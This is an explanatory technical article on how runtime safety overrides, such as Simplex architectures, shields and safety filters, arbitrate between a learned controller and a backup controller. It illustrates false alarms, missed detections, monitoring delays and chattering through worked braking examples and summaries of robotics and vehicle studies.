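# When a learned policy and a safety override recommend different actions: rules for deciding between them

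## A learned policy, a safety override and one action to choose

Many robots, vehicles and software agents run on a learned policy, a controller trained to pursue a task such as reaching a destination. At each step, the policy proposes an action based on the latest observations. Where a bad action could injure someone or wreck the machine, engineers often put a safety override between the policy and the motors. The override can pass on the proposed action or replace it. A machine can carry out only one action at a time, so engineers need a rule for choosing when the policy and the override recommend different ones.

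The system has four parts. The learned policy proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the present state or the proposed action is dangerous. A backup controller, usually far simpler than the policy, provides an action that keeps the system safe, often by sacrificing progress on the task, such as braking a car or making a drone hover. An arbitration rule then uses the proposed action and the monitor's result to determine the executed action, which is sent to the motors. An intervention is any step at which the override makes the executed action differ from the proposed one.

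Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the override as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the executed action. The executed action must keep the system within its safety rules and, only as far as that allows, should stay as close as possible to the proposed one. "Close" usually refers to the difference between the two signals at that instant, but it can also refer to the total deviation over time. A rule that simply hands control to the backup controller does not use closeness at all while the intervention lasts.

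### Why designers keep the two jobs apart

A single policy could in principle learn both jobs if its training included a penalty for dangerous behaviour, but it is hard to show that it has learned them. Such penalties are hard to weight, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and they guarantee nothing once the system is in operation. Testing is not enough either. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many.

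Mathematical proofs about large networks remain impractical for most purposes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that formal verification still has severe problems with scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to such models. Specification is difficult because a safety rule concerns objects, distances and speeds, while a network that drives from camera images works on pixels. Engineers have to connect the two before they have a claim to prove.

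Networks can also go wrong because of inputs unlike the training data, small malicious changes to the input that a person would not notice, and erratic timing (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Common software and hardware for running networks are designed for good average speed, so an individual answer can arrive late. This matters more in a vehicle than in a chatbot, because a correct steering command may be wrong by the time it arrives.

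The override has to keep the system safe whatever the policy proposes, so its safety proof doesn't refer to the policy's inner workings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the proof therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the policy. If developers retrain the policy every few weeks, not having to repeat the proof is the main appeal of keeping the override separate.

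The separation also simplifies the policy's design. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) considers an ideal override that changes an action only when that action would take the system straight out of the region where safety is still possible. It shows that, with such an override in place, a designer can optimise the policy for the task alone and still reach the best performance that any safe controller could achieve. In practice, performance is lost when an override falls short of this ideal and intervenes too early. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds that numerical methods come close to the ideal for systems with few state variables and known equations of motion. For systems with many variables, it recommends learned approximations, which bring some of the verification problem back into the override.

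An override adds parts that can fail, evidence for a certifier to examine and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller could do the whole job or where designers can verify the main controller exhaustively. With an override, designers then have to show that the monitor, the backup controller and the arbitration rule work, and the usual approach is to keep those parts simple enough to check. Hobbs and colleagues also don't think an override justifies installing a policy in which nobody has any confidence.

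### The constraint set and the safe set

The monitor needs a definition of danger to judge an action, and checking only whether the current state breaks the safety rule is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving straight at a wall. The car's state consists of its distance *d* to the wall and its speed *v* towards it. The safety rule is that the car must not pass through the wall, so *d* must never fall below zero. The states that satisfy the rule at this moment make up the constraint set.

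A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only the constraint set would therefore raise the alarm too late. The monitor has to use a smaller region, the safe set, which contains the states in the constraint set from which some available control can avoid a violation forever.

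For the car this region has an exact formula. Suppose that motor and brakes can change the speed by at most 1 m/s each second, in either direction. Full braking from speed *v* then takes *v* seconds, at an average speed of *v*/2, and covers *v*²/2 metres. A car moving towards the wall is in the safe set when

*d* ≥ *v*²/2, or equivalently *h* = 2*d* − *v*² ≥ 0.

A car that is standing still or backing away needs only *d* ≥ 0.

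Invariance lets us check that a system can satisfy its constraints for ever without checking infinitely many future moments. If some control can always hold the state inside a set, and the whole set lies within the constraint set, then a state that starts there can be kept from ever violating the constraints. Wang and colleagues present the underlying theorem, which goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. If the set's boundary is smooth enough, it suffices to find, at each boundary point, one available action that does not push the state outwards.

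The car barely passes this test. With acceleration *a*, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed grows at rate *a*, so *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *a*). Under full braking, *a* = −1, *h* stays constant until the car stops. Any weaker braking makes *h* fall. Full braking is therefore the only acceptable action on the boundary, where *h* = 0, while the car has some freedom in the interior.

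Wang and colleagues, like Hobbs and colleagues, use "safe set" for any part of the constraint set in which some control can keep the system, and call the largest such part the maximal safe set or viability kernel. Here, "safe set" means the largest one. This matters because small safe sets are easy to find but nearly useless. For example, the states in which a car is parked without touching the wall form a safe set. Hsu and colleagues similarly note that a robot that never moves avoids collisions but may not satisfy its customers. An override is conservative if it guards a needlessly small region, since it then stops the policy from doing things that would have ended well, and permissive if it intervenes only when it must.

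The safe set also depends on the particular machine, including the condition of its brakes. If worn brakes could slow it at only 0.9 m/s², the stopping distance would be *v*²/1.8, and some states that were previously safe would become unsafe.

### Two metres from the wall

In this example, the car is 2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1.9 m/s. The controllers choose an acceleration every 0.1 s, the control period in Hobbs and colleagues' simulation, and the car keeps that acceleration until the next choice. The learned policy proposes +1, full acceleration towards the wall, and the backup controller recommends −1, full braking.

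At +1 m/s², the car travels 1.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = 0.195 m in the next period and reaches 2.0 m/s. At −1 m/s², it travels 0.185 m and slows to 1.8 m/s.

| | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.000 m | 1.9 m/s | 1.805 m | Yes |
| After 0.1 s at +1 (policy) | 1.805 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.000 m | No |
| After 0.1 s at −1 (backup) | 1.815 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.620 m | Yes |

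The present state is safe, with 19.5 cm to spare, but the proposed action is unsafe. After one period of it, the car would still be 1.805 m from the wall, but even full braking from then on would end in a collision about 1.4 s later, at roughly 0.6 m/s. The monitor therefore has to test the state that the proposed action would produce, because once the present state fails the test, no action can prevent a collision.

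Checking each step this way lets an override protect against a policy that nobody understands. If the car starts in the safe set, the monitor allows a proposed action only when it leads to another state in the set. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes, which also keeps the car in the set. The car therefore never leaves the set, even if the policy picks accelerations at random. This argument depends on accurate readings of distance and speed, brakes that perform as modeled, and a model of the car's motion that is accurate enough. With the worn brakes above, the car would need 2.006 m to stop from its present state and could no longer stop in time.

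The right action for the car is less settled than the table suggests. Full braking is safe, but accelerations between −1 and +1 are also possible, and the arbitration rules do not all lead to the same one.

### From factory upgrades to safety filters

The idea is older than today's learned controllers, and it began with a fear of new software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise the yield and quality of its product. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars, and the technician who wrote the code had left.

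The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the machines, the old majority outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new program had a bug, the system failed. The Simplex architecture, which the three developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, let the new controller run while software monitored the physical plant, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while the audience was invited to insert arbitrary bugs into the running control program. The three reported that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

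Lui Sha later condensed the principle into the phrase "using simplicity to control complexity", which *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains with a sorting program. The program has a slow sorting method that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. It runs the fast one, checks that the output is in order, and falls back on the slow one if the output is wrong or late. Software that controls a physical system, by contrast, usually cannot tell whether a steering command is correct, because no quick check exists, but it can often tell whether the system would still be recoverable after the command. So the override rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others. In the car, the monitor checks only whether the car could still stop, not whether driving towards a wall is sensible.

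Other fields developed or borrowed the same design and gave it different names. Aerospace engineers use "runtime assurance" for any scheme in which a monitor and a trusted fallback guard an unverified controller while it runs. Simplex is the form that switches fully from one controller to the other. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, the term is "shield", following *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017). They generated shields automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The main drawback they named is that someone must first supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Control theorists prefer "safety filter", which covers mechanisms that adjust a proposed action as well as those that replace it. The main controller can also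 be a person, such as the pilot in the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system.

### Local and global

The terms "local" and "global" describe the difference in scope between the two layers. A learned policy is local because it turns current observations into an action for one task and is trained to perform well on that task. If the car's task is to reach a marker beside the wall quickly, +1 may be a very good action, and it causes no harm over the next tenth of a second.

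The safety rule applies to the whole vehicle at every future moment, whichever policy is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "for the entire system, and for all time". Good performance by one component or at one moment does not provide this guarantee by itself. Zheng and colleagues stress that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

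Even a global guarantee covers only a specified class of failures under stated operating conditions, and Hsu and colleagues reject reading such guarantees as "absolute safety". An override based on the distance to a wall does not protect a pedestrian who steps out from the side. A rule with wider scope also does not necessarily have better information. The backup controller is cruder by design, and the monitor may work from fewer observations than the policy, so a disagreement between the policy and the override does not by itself show which one is mistaken.

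## How the two come to disagree

When the override activates, we know only that the proposed action failed the monitor's test. Whether the intervention was right depends on what would have happened without it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | No harm was coming | Harm was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Override does not intervene | Correct | Missed detection (Type II error) |
| Override intervenes | False alarm (Type I error) | Correct |

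The names of the errors come from statistics. Hobbs and colleagues take "no collision is imminent" as the default hypothesis. A false alarm is a Type I error because it means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, while a missed detection means keeping it when it is false.

The number of errors of each sort that a designer can accept depends on their consequences. An elevator door that reopens for nobody wastes a few seconds, while one that closes on a person can injure them. A false alarm is far more serious in the F-16's ground-collision system. One pilot told researchers that a single unneeded pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare real danger is.

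The table doesn't show why the policy and the override disagreed, or whether the backup controller's action was better. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, trace conflicts between road users to incompatible goals, inconsistent beliefs and opposing behaviours. They also distinguish actual conflicts from those that are only believed to exist, in which some joint course of action would satisfy everyone. Both distinctions also apply to two controllers in one machine.

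### An action with no way back

Suppose an aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres from another. The gap is slightly wider than that, and the policy recommends continuing to close it at a speed that would leave the aircraft unable to turn, climb or descend in time. The override should prevail here, whatever reward the action would earn. The monitor can detect this case with its usual test of the state that the action would produce.

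Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, trained a policy to drive a simulated racing car on tracks with gentle corners, then ran it on tracks with sharp ones. The policy alone crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With an override whose model of the car matched the simulator, the car never crashed.

Results like this make it attractive to always give the safety override priority. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, applied this rule to a simulated car that learns to turn left across oncoming traffic. An emergency-braking controller takes over whenever the learned controller's action breaks the safety constraint, even if that sacrifices all efficiency and comfort. The rule works if the monitor assesses the danger correctly and the backup controller's action causes no harm itself. In the remaining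 conflicts, at least one of these conditions can fail.

### A safe action that the override blocks

Suppose the car that is driving towards a wall and can brake at 1 m/s² starts 3 m away, again at 1.9 m/s, and the policy proposes full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 2.805 m from the wall at 2.0 m/s and would need 2 m to stop, so the action is safe with 80 cm to spare. But if the engineers were unsure of the brakes and had the monitor assume only 0.7 m/s², it would calculate a stopping distance of 2²/1.4 = 2.86 m and block the action. The policy should have prevailed, because the override prevented no harm and slowed the car's progress.

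Overrides also underestimate the safe set for reasons other than caution. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, for complex machines, a safe set calculated in advance may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Missing information is another cause. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines this cause in robots that plan with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how those numbers will change.

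An override that works only from the latent cannot distinguish two situations that the compression maps to the same numbers. If an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the override can block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too. Mootz and colleagues use this to prove a minimum for how many safe actions such an override must block. They group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken at similar latents. An override that makes one decision per cell and blocks every dangerous action in the data must also block every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one.

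They then steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it, and set each override to miss about 2% of dangerous actions. An override that read the planner's own latent refused 30% of safe actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training didn't help (32%), but an override with a separate image encoder, trained only on safety, refused 16%. The difference was larger over whole trips. When the goal was reachable, the ball ended up short of it without a collision in 61% of trips with the first override, 68% with the one whose latent was also trained on safety labels, and 22% with the separate encoder. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder allowed somewhat more contact with the walls.

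A monitor that blocks a safe action cannot distinguish it from a dangerous one. A second check can do so by simulating the backup controller from the state the action would have reached, using the best model available. If the simulated machine recovers, the block was a false alarm. Mootz and colleagues labelled their recorded actions this way, with braking as the backup.

### Safe for the vehicle, wrong for the mission

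A command can keep a car clear of every other vehicle and still make it miss the last turn to a required checkpoint. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes an override for this kind of conflict. Its mission layer tracks required checkpoints, restricted regions and the remaining fuel budget, and checks each high-level command before the car acts on it. A platform layer below monitors the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the margin to the road's edge. If a command fails the mission layer's check, a fallback controller in the platform layer keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

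The check looks at successor states, the states that would follow from the command. For each of the next *H* steps, the monitor predicts the vehicle's state *x* and its mission progress *z*. It accepts the command only if every predicted pair (*x*, *z*) lies in

*A* = *S*ₚ ∩ *S*ₘ,

where *S*ₚ contains the states that respect the driving limits and *S*ₘ those from which the car can still complete the mission. *S*ₘ extends the idea of the safe set to the whole trip, since a car that has broken no mission rule yet may already have too little fuel to finish.

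Tsai and Hariri injected three types of faulty command into a highway simulator. Some made the car reach a checkpoint late or skip it, some took the car near or through a restricted region, and some wasted so much of the budget that the mission became hard or impossible to finish. They tested each override on the same 108 runs.

| Override | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallbacks per run |
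|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Platform only, Simplex switching | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Platform only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission and platform, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The platform-only overrides scored zeros because their monitors, by design, have no information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked mission rules only in the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback constantly, yet the car completed no more missions than with no override. By the time a mission rule is broken, it is usually too late to repair the plan. Looking one step ahead raised completion to 52%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%, with almost no gain beyond that. But the monitor that looked four steps ahead also rejected 8% of feasible commands in runs without faults.

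A smaller test used a learned policy, an existing network trained for highway driving. It completed 28% of 36 missions without an override, 25% with a platform-only override and 75% with the mission-level override. The network had not been trained on the mission, so the test provides little evidence about a policy that already accounts for checkpoints and fuel.

The full override still failed in 30 of the 108 main runs. The fallback had already activated in all 30, and platform safety failed in 24 of them. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the weak point is recovery more than detection, and they propose adding stronger recovery control and replanning.

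A system with both monitors can easily recognise this conflict, because the command passes the platform check and fails the mission check. The mission layer should then prevail. But the system also needs a ranking of its limits for cases where the only way to avoid a collision leads through a restricted region. Both limits may be there for safety, so the rule "safety always wins" can't be used to choose between them.

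The two sometimes disagree because the override looks less far ahead than the policy. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 small drones whose learned policy keeps them apart by changing their speed. The override checked separation and closing speed one second ahead, while the policy had learned manoeuvres that unfold over many seconds. Adding the override barely changed the number of near collisions, which the study defines as passes within 100 metres. At its most cautious setting, it changed almost every action when satellite positioning was good, again with no gain in safety. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the one-step rule breaking up manoeuvres that would have ended well. Their override was hand-designed and had only three possible actions, so a better one might have done more. Still, an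 intervention rate near 100% with no fall in near collisions is a good sign that the policy's actions should have been kept.

### A backup controller with another goal

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup while its override keeps the gripper from touching anything. When the policy reaches for the cup, the override pushes the gripper away. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this conflict in *Your Model Already Knows* by removing the target from the override's list of obstacles. They identify the target from the policy's attention, internal weights that indicate which parts of the image influence its action. If no object stands out clearly enough, the override treats everything in the scene as an obstacle, including the cup.

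A standoff can also arise when the override makes only the smallest correction needed. Consider a robot whose controller sets its velocity directly, with a goal on the far side of an obstacle. Let *k*(*x*) be the velocity that the controller requests at position *x*. Let *h*(*x*) be zero at the obstacle's edge and positive outside it, so that its gradient ∇*h* points straight away from the obstacle. In this simple case, the condition that Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive for getting stuck becomes

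*h*(*x*) = 0 and *k*(*x*) = δ∇*h*(*x*) for some δ < 0.

When a robot is at the edge of an obstacle and the controller pushes it straight in, the override cancels the whole push and the robot stays where it is. If the obstacle is round and the controller always heads straight for the goal, a small sideways nudge frees the robot. With other shapes and controllers, Mestres and colleagues found resting points that draw the robot back after a nudge. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) removed such points in simulation by tuning the controller and the override together. Where the robot has to go round an obstacle, at least one unstable resting point remains for topological reasons.

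On public roads, the backup controller's usual goal is to stop. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) used news reports and public records to collect incidents in which stopping caused trouble. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of one neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the path of an ambulance near a fatal shooting and stayed there until emergency workers moved it by hand. These incidents show that a stationary car can put other people at risk, though a collection of failures can't show how often stopping prevented a crash. *Automated vehicles* (2026) adds that engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, and that driving off again after a while can confuse surrounding traffic.

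The system can detect a standoff from its own log, where the same proposal and refusal repeat step after step while the machine hardly moves. The override should still block the collision, but the task remains undone and waiting may be dangerous, so the machine needs another option, such as a way round the obstacle, a road shoulder to stop on or a human who can take over. The designers of the F-16 system planned for the harm an override can do by requiring it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions.

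### Different sensors, different models

The policy and the override may also disagree because they work from different information, and either can be wrong. Borquez and Fisac lowered the grip of their simulated track from a friction coefficient of 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the override's model. A permissive override, which had prevented every crash on the normal track, now allowed crashes in 10 of 60 laps, while a more conservative one still allowed none. They point out that a deployed system generally can't tell when its override's assumptions no longer hold.

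They used the policy's confidence as a substitute signal. A separate network measured how unfamiliar the current observations were compared with the policy's training data, and the override became more cautious as unfamiliarity rose. The car completed all 60 slippery laps, half a second faster per lap than with the fixed conservative override. Although the network did not measure grip, the method worked because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar to the policy and where low grip mattered most. The override might not become more cautious on a slippery patch of a familiar corner.

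Agreement between the two is weak evidence if they share their inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an override using the same corrupted camera stream, map or latent as the planner can repeat the planner's error. Mootz and colleagues tested a related problem with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The override that read the planner's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, and in 116 pairs it accepted the push in both. The camera image showed the block, but compression had discarded it. The override with its own encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

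When bad information causes the disagreement, correcting the information can work better than overruling the action. Zongo and Wei gave their drone policy the most dangerous traffic positions consistent with the uncertainty in the satellite signal and let it choose the response. Near collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation run, averaged over different levels of signal quality. But when the signal was perfect, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist.

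Always letting the safety override win is most dangerous when the override has bad data, as fatal aircraft accidents have shown. An override therefore needs checks on its inputs. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that detect missing signals from components and readings outside a plausible range. The F-16 system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a fault in the navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

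## Switching to a backup controller and back

At each control step, the Simplex architecture sends the motors either the policy's action, unchanged, or the backup controller's.

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would produce by the next step.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the system executes the proposed action.
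4. Otherwise, the system executes the backup controller's action.

For the car that is 2 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s, the policy proposes +1. After one step at +1, the backup controller could no longer stop the car before the wall, so the car executes −1. Coasting would also have been safe for this step, with 5 mm to spare, but the rule cannot choose an action that neither controller recommended.

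The third step depends on one particular backup controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) defines that controller's recoverable region, *R*, as the states from which it can keep the system safe. No state in *R* breaks a safety rule, and the backup's action in any state of *R* leads to another state of *R*. The takeover condition must hold whenever the proposed action would lead out of *R*. It may also hold at other times, which reduces performance but not safety.

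Full braking stops the car in the shortest possible distance, so for this backup *R* is the whole safe set. A gentler backup that brakes at 0.5 m/s² would need *v*² metres to stop, so at 1.9 m/s the override would have to take over at least 3.61 m from the wall. Improving the backup controller can therefore make an override more permissive without any change to the policy.

### Computing the region beforehand or simulating the backup

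For the car, the test in step 3 is a one-line formula. For most machines, engineers either compute the recoverable region at design time and store it for the monitor to look up during operation, or have the monitor simulate the backup controller at every step.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, computed it beforehand. Their microgrid was a simulated small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of its target. They described the region with a barrier certificate, a function *h*(*x*) that is positive only in states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The monitor estimates *h* one control period η ahead from its present value and its rates of change under the proposed action *u*:

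*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) = *h* + η*ḣ* + ½η²*ḧ* + …

The backup takes over if *ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − λ(*u*) ≤ 0, where λ(*u*) is an upper bound on the error from cutting the series short. It also takes over if the state is so close to its operating limits that this bound might not apply.

For the car's function *h* = 2*d* − *v*², all derivatives beyond the second are zero, so λ is zero. The current value of *h* is 0.39. An acceleration of +1 would lower it to 0.39 − 0.76 − 0.02 = −0.39 in 0.1 s, which is negative, so the backup takes over. An acceleration of −1 would keep *h* at 0.39.

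Since *h* is large in open space and falls to zero at the edge of the region, a takeover test has the form *h* ≤ ε and a release test the form *h* ≥ ε. A takeover test printed as *h*(*x*) ≥ ε has the inequality backwards, because it would put the backup in charge in open space and the policy in charge next to the wall. If the monitor uses only the current value of *h*, ε must be at least as large as the most *h* can fall before the next check. For the car at 1.9 m/s, ε must therefore be at least 0.78.

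Checking a precomputed region takes little computation. The certificates for the microgrid were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, which a processor evaluates almost instantly. Precomputed regions are usually smaller than necessary, but in this case the difference was slight. When Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage, the backup took over after 127 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit.

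Simulation avoids the design-time calculation and can use the exact present situation, but it has to finish in time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, simulated groups of F-16 aircraft on a laptop at about 55 times real speed per aircraft. At that rate, checking 20 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 5.5 seconds, but their controllers chose new commands every two seconds. Uncertainty adds work because the monitor must then follow the whole set of states the system might reach. This took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear motion, but it is usually too slow to run on board nonlinear machines.

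Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combined the two approaches in a design for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They divided the possible curvatures of the path into ranges and computed a recoverable region *A*ₖ for each range *k*. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and requires the predicted state to be in every corresponding region:

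*A* = ⋂ *A*ₖ, over the ranges *k* that the path ahead may contain.

The region is larger when it only has to hold for the relevant curvatures instead of every possible bend. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each backup controller. On the robot, a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within the 50 ms control period.

The result depends on how accurately the monitor estimates the path's curvature. When the monitor fitted the curve to a long stretch of path, it could underestimate a sharp bend and miss a danger, but with a short stretch, noise caused false alarms. Jäger and colleagues chose the long stretch for the real robot.

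### How early the monitor has to act

The rule above assumes that the monitor checks each action before the motors receive it. In many robots, the monitor, the policy and the backup run as separate programs on their own schedules, so a takeover takes time. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots and derives the margin needed to allow for this delay. In its design, the monitor samples the state every Δ seconds and the backup runs at least that often.

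Suppose the monitor leaves the policy in charge at time *T*. It cannot reconsider until *T* + Δ. If it orders a takeover then, the backup may not get its turn to send a command until *T* + 2Δ. The monitor may therefore leave the policy in charge at *T* only if nothing the policy could do would take the system out of *R* within 2Δ. Write Reach(*x*, *t*) for all the states that the system could reach from *x* within time *t* under any actions. The backup must take over if

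Reach(*x*, 2Δ) ⊄ *R*.

This is enough to keep the system safe. If the test passes at *T*, the system stays in *R* at least until *T* + 2Δ. At the next sample, at least Δ of that time remains, which is long enough for the backup to act. From then on, the backup keeps the system in *R*.

For the car, the worst the policy can do is to accelerate fully. After τ seconds of that, the car can still stop in time only if it began at a distance of

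*d* ≥ *v*²/2 + 2*v*τ + τ².

At 1.9 m/s, the car needs 2.195 m under the step-by-step rule (τ = 0.1 s) and 2.605 m with a separate monitor that samples every 0.1 s (τ = 0.2 s). If the monitor sampled only twice a second, τ would be 1 s and the car would need 6.605 m. The test does not depend on the action the policy proposes, so it would trigger a takeover within that distance even if the policy were already braking.

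Desai and colleagues tested the design on drones. Flying between four points took 10 seconds with the fast, unverified controller alone, but the drone sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 seconds with switching. In a longer simulation of 104 hours and about 1,500 km, the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and the backups averted 109 potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the backup did not run in time. The proof relied on the backup running every Δ seconds, which the ordinary operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

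An inaccurate model also uses up the margin. In a simulation that used the same equations as the recoverable regions, Jäger and colleagues kept their robot within 1 m of its path by predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead. On the real robot, with deliberately injected steering faults, the deviation reached 11.4 m. Predicting five periods ahead still allowed violations. Only 15 periods (0.75 s) kept every configuration within the limit, and the largest deviation was then 0.68 m. They found this horizon by trial, so the evidence for safety on the real robot comes from driving tests, not the proof. They propose including wheel slip and motor delays in the design-time calculation.

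### Latched and unlatched designs

Returning control from the backup requires a separate rule from the one that triggers the takeover. In the original Simplex designs, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller. This latched design cannot chatter, or switch rapidly between controllers, and it makes sense if a takeover probably means that the new software has a bug. However, a learned policy may fail in one unusual situation and do well in the next, and a latched design then prevents it from completing the task.

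*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss with a simulated car. On a freeway route, the median trip took 565 seconds with a latched override and 362 seconds with the paper's unlatched one. On a suburban route, the car finished all 30 trips with the unlatched override and none with the latched one, because the backup controller could not complete that route even when it drove the whole way.

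The simplest unlatched design returns control as soon as the takeover condition no longer holds. Suppose the car's policy keeps proposing full acceleration (+1). Full braking preserves the 19.5 cm of spare distance, while one step of full acceleration at speed *v* would use 0.2*v* + 0.01 metres of it. After one second of braking, the car is moving at 0.9 m/s and a step of full acceleration would use 19 cm, so the monitor accepts the proposal. A tenth of a second later, only 5 mm is left, and the backup has to brake fully again until the car stops.

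The motor has swung from full braking to full acceleration and back for no benefit. If the backup also reversed away from the wall after stopping, the policy would drive toward it again, and the two would alternate for as long as the policy kept recommending forward motion. This switching, called chattering, wears out machinery and makes the motion jerky.

### Release conditions that limit chattering

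A release condition can require more than one acceptable action from the policy. For example, the system can simulate the policy for several steps and return control to it only if the backup would not have to take over again during those steps. The table shows this condition for the car, whose backup brakes to a standstill and stays there.

| Steps that must pass before release | Braking time before release | Speed at release | Steps before the next takeover |
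|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 0.9 m/s | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 s | 0.3 m/s | 2 |
| 3 | 1.8 s | 0.1 m/s | 3 |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 0 m/s | 4 |
| 5 | Never releases | – | – |

Each additional step the condition requires lets the policy run for longer at a time but keeps the backup in control for longer. If the condition requires five steps, the policy never regains control, because even from a standstill the car has too little room for half a second of full acceleration.

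Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, measured the same trade-off while four-legged robots learned to walk. A recovery controller took over when the robot's height, tilt or sideways motion passed a limit. Ideally, they wanted to use the fewest recovery steps after which the policy could run for the rest of a planning window without another takeover. Searching for that number was too slow for some robots with on-board computers, so they used a simpler check. While the recovery controller was in charge, they predicted the next *w* steps under the policy and switched back to the policy only if none of those steps would trigger a takeover.

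They varied *w* for a simulated robot learning to walk with its feet close together, as on a catwalk. One step lasted 0.016 s.

| Steps checked (*w*) | Falls during training | Steps under the recovery controller | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Looking 10 steps ahead cut falls by 39% and increased recovery steps by only 9%. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of 10 cut falls by another 39% but increased recovery steps by 67%. The differences in reward were small compared with the variation between runs.

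Another option is to require a larger margin for release than for takeover, a form of hysteresis. The SOTER framework returns control to the policy only in a smaller set of states, from which no actions could take the system out of *R* within 2Δ. The policy then keeps control for at least one monitoring period. The framework also requires the backup to eventually bring the system into this smaller set from anywhere in *R*. Without that condition, the policy might never regain control, as in the last row of the car's table.

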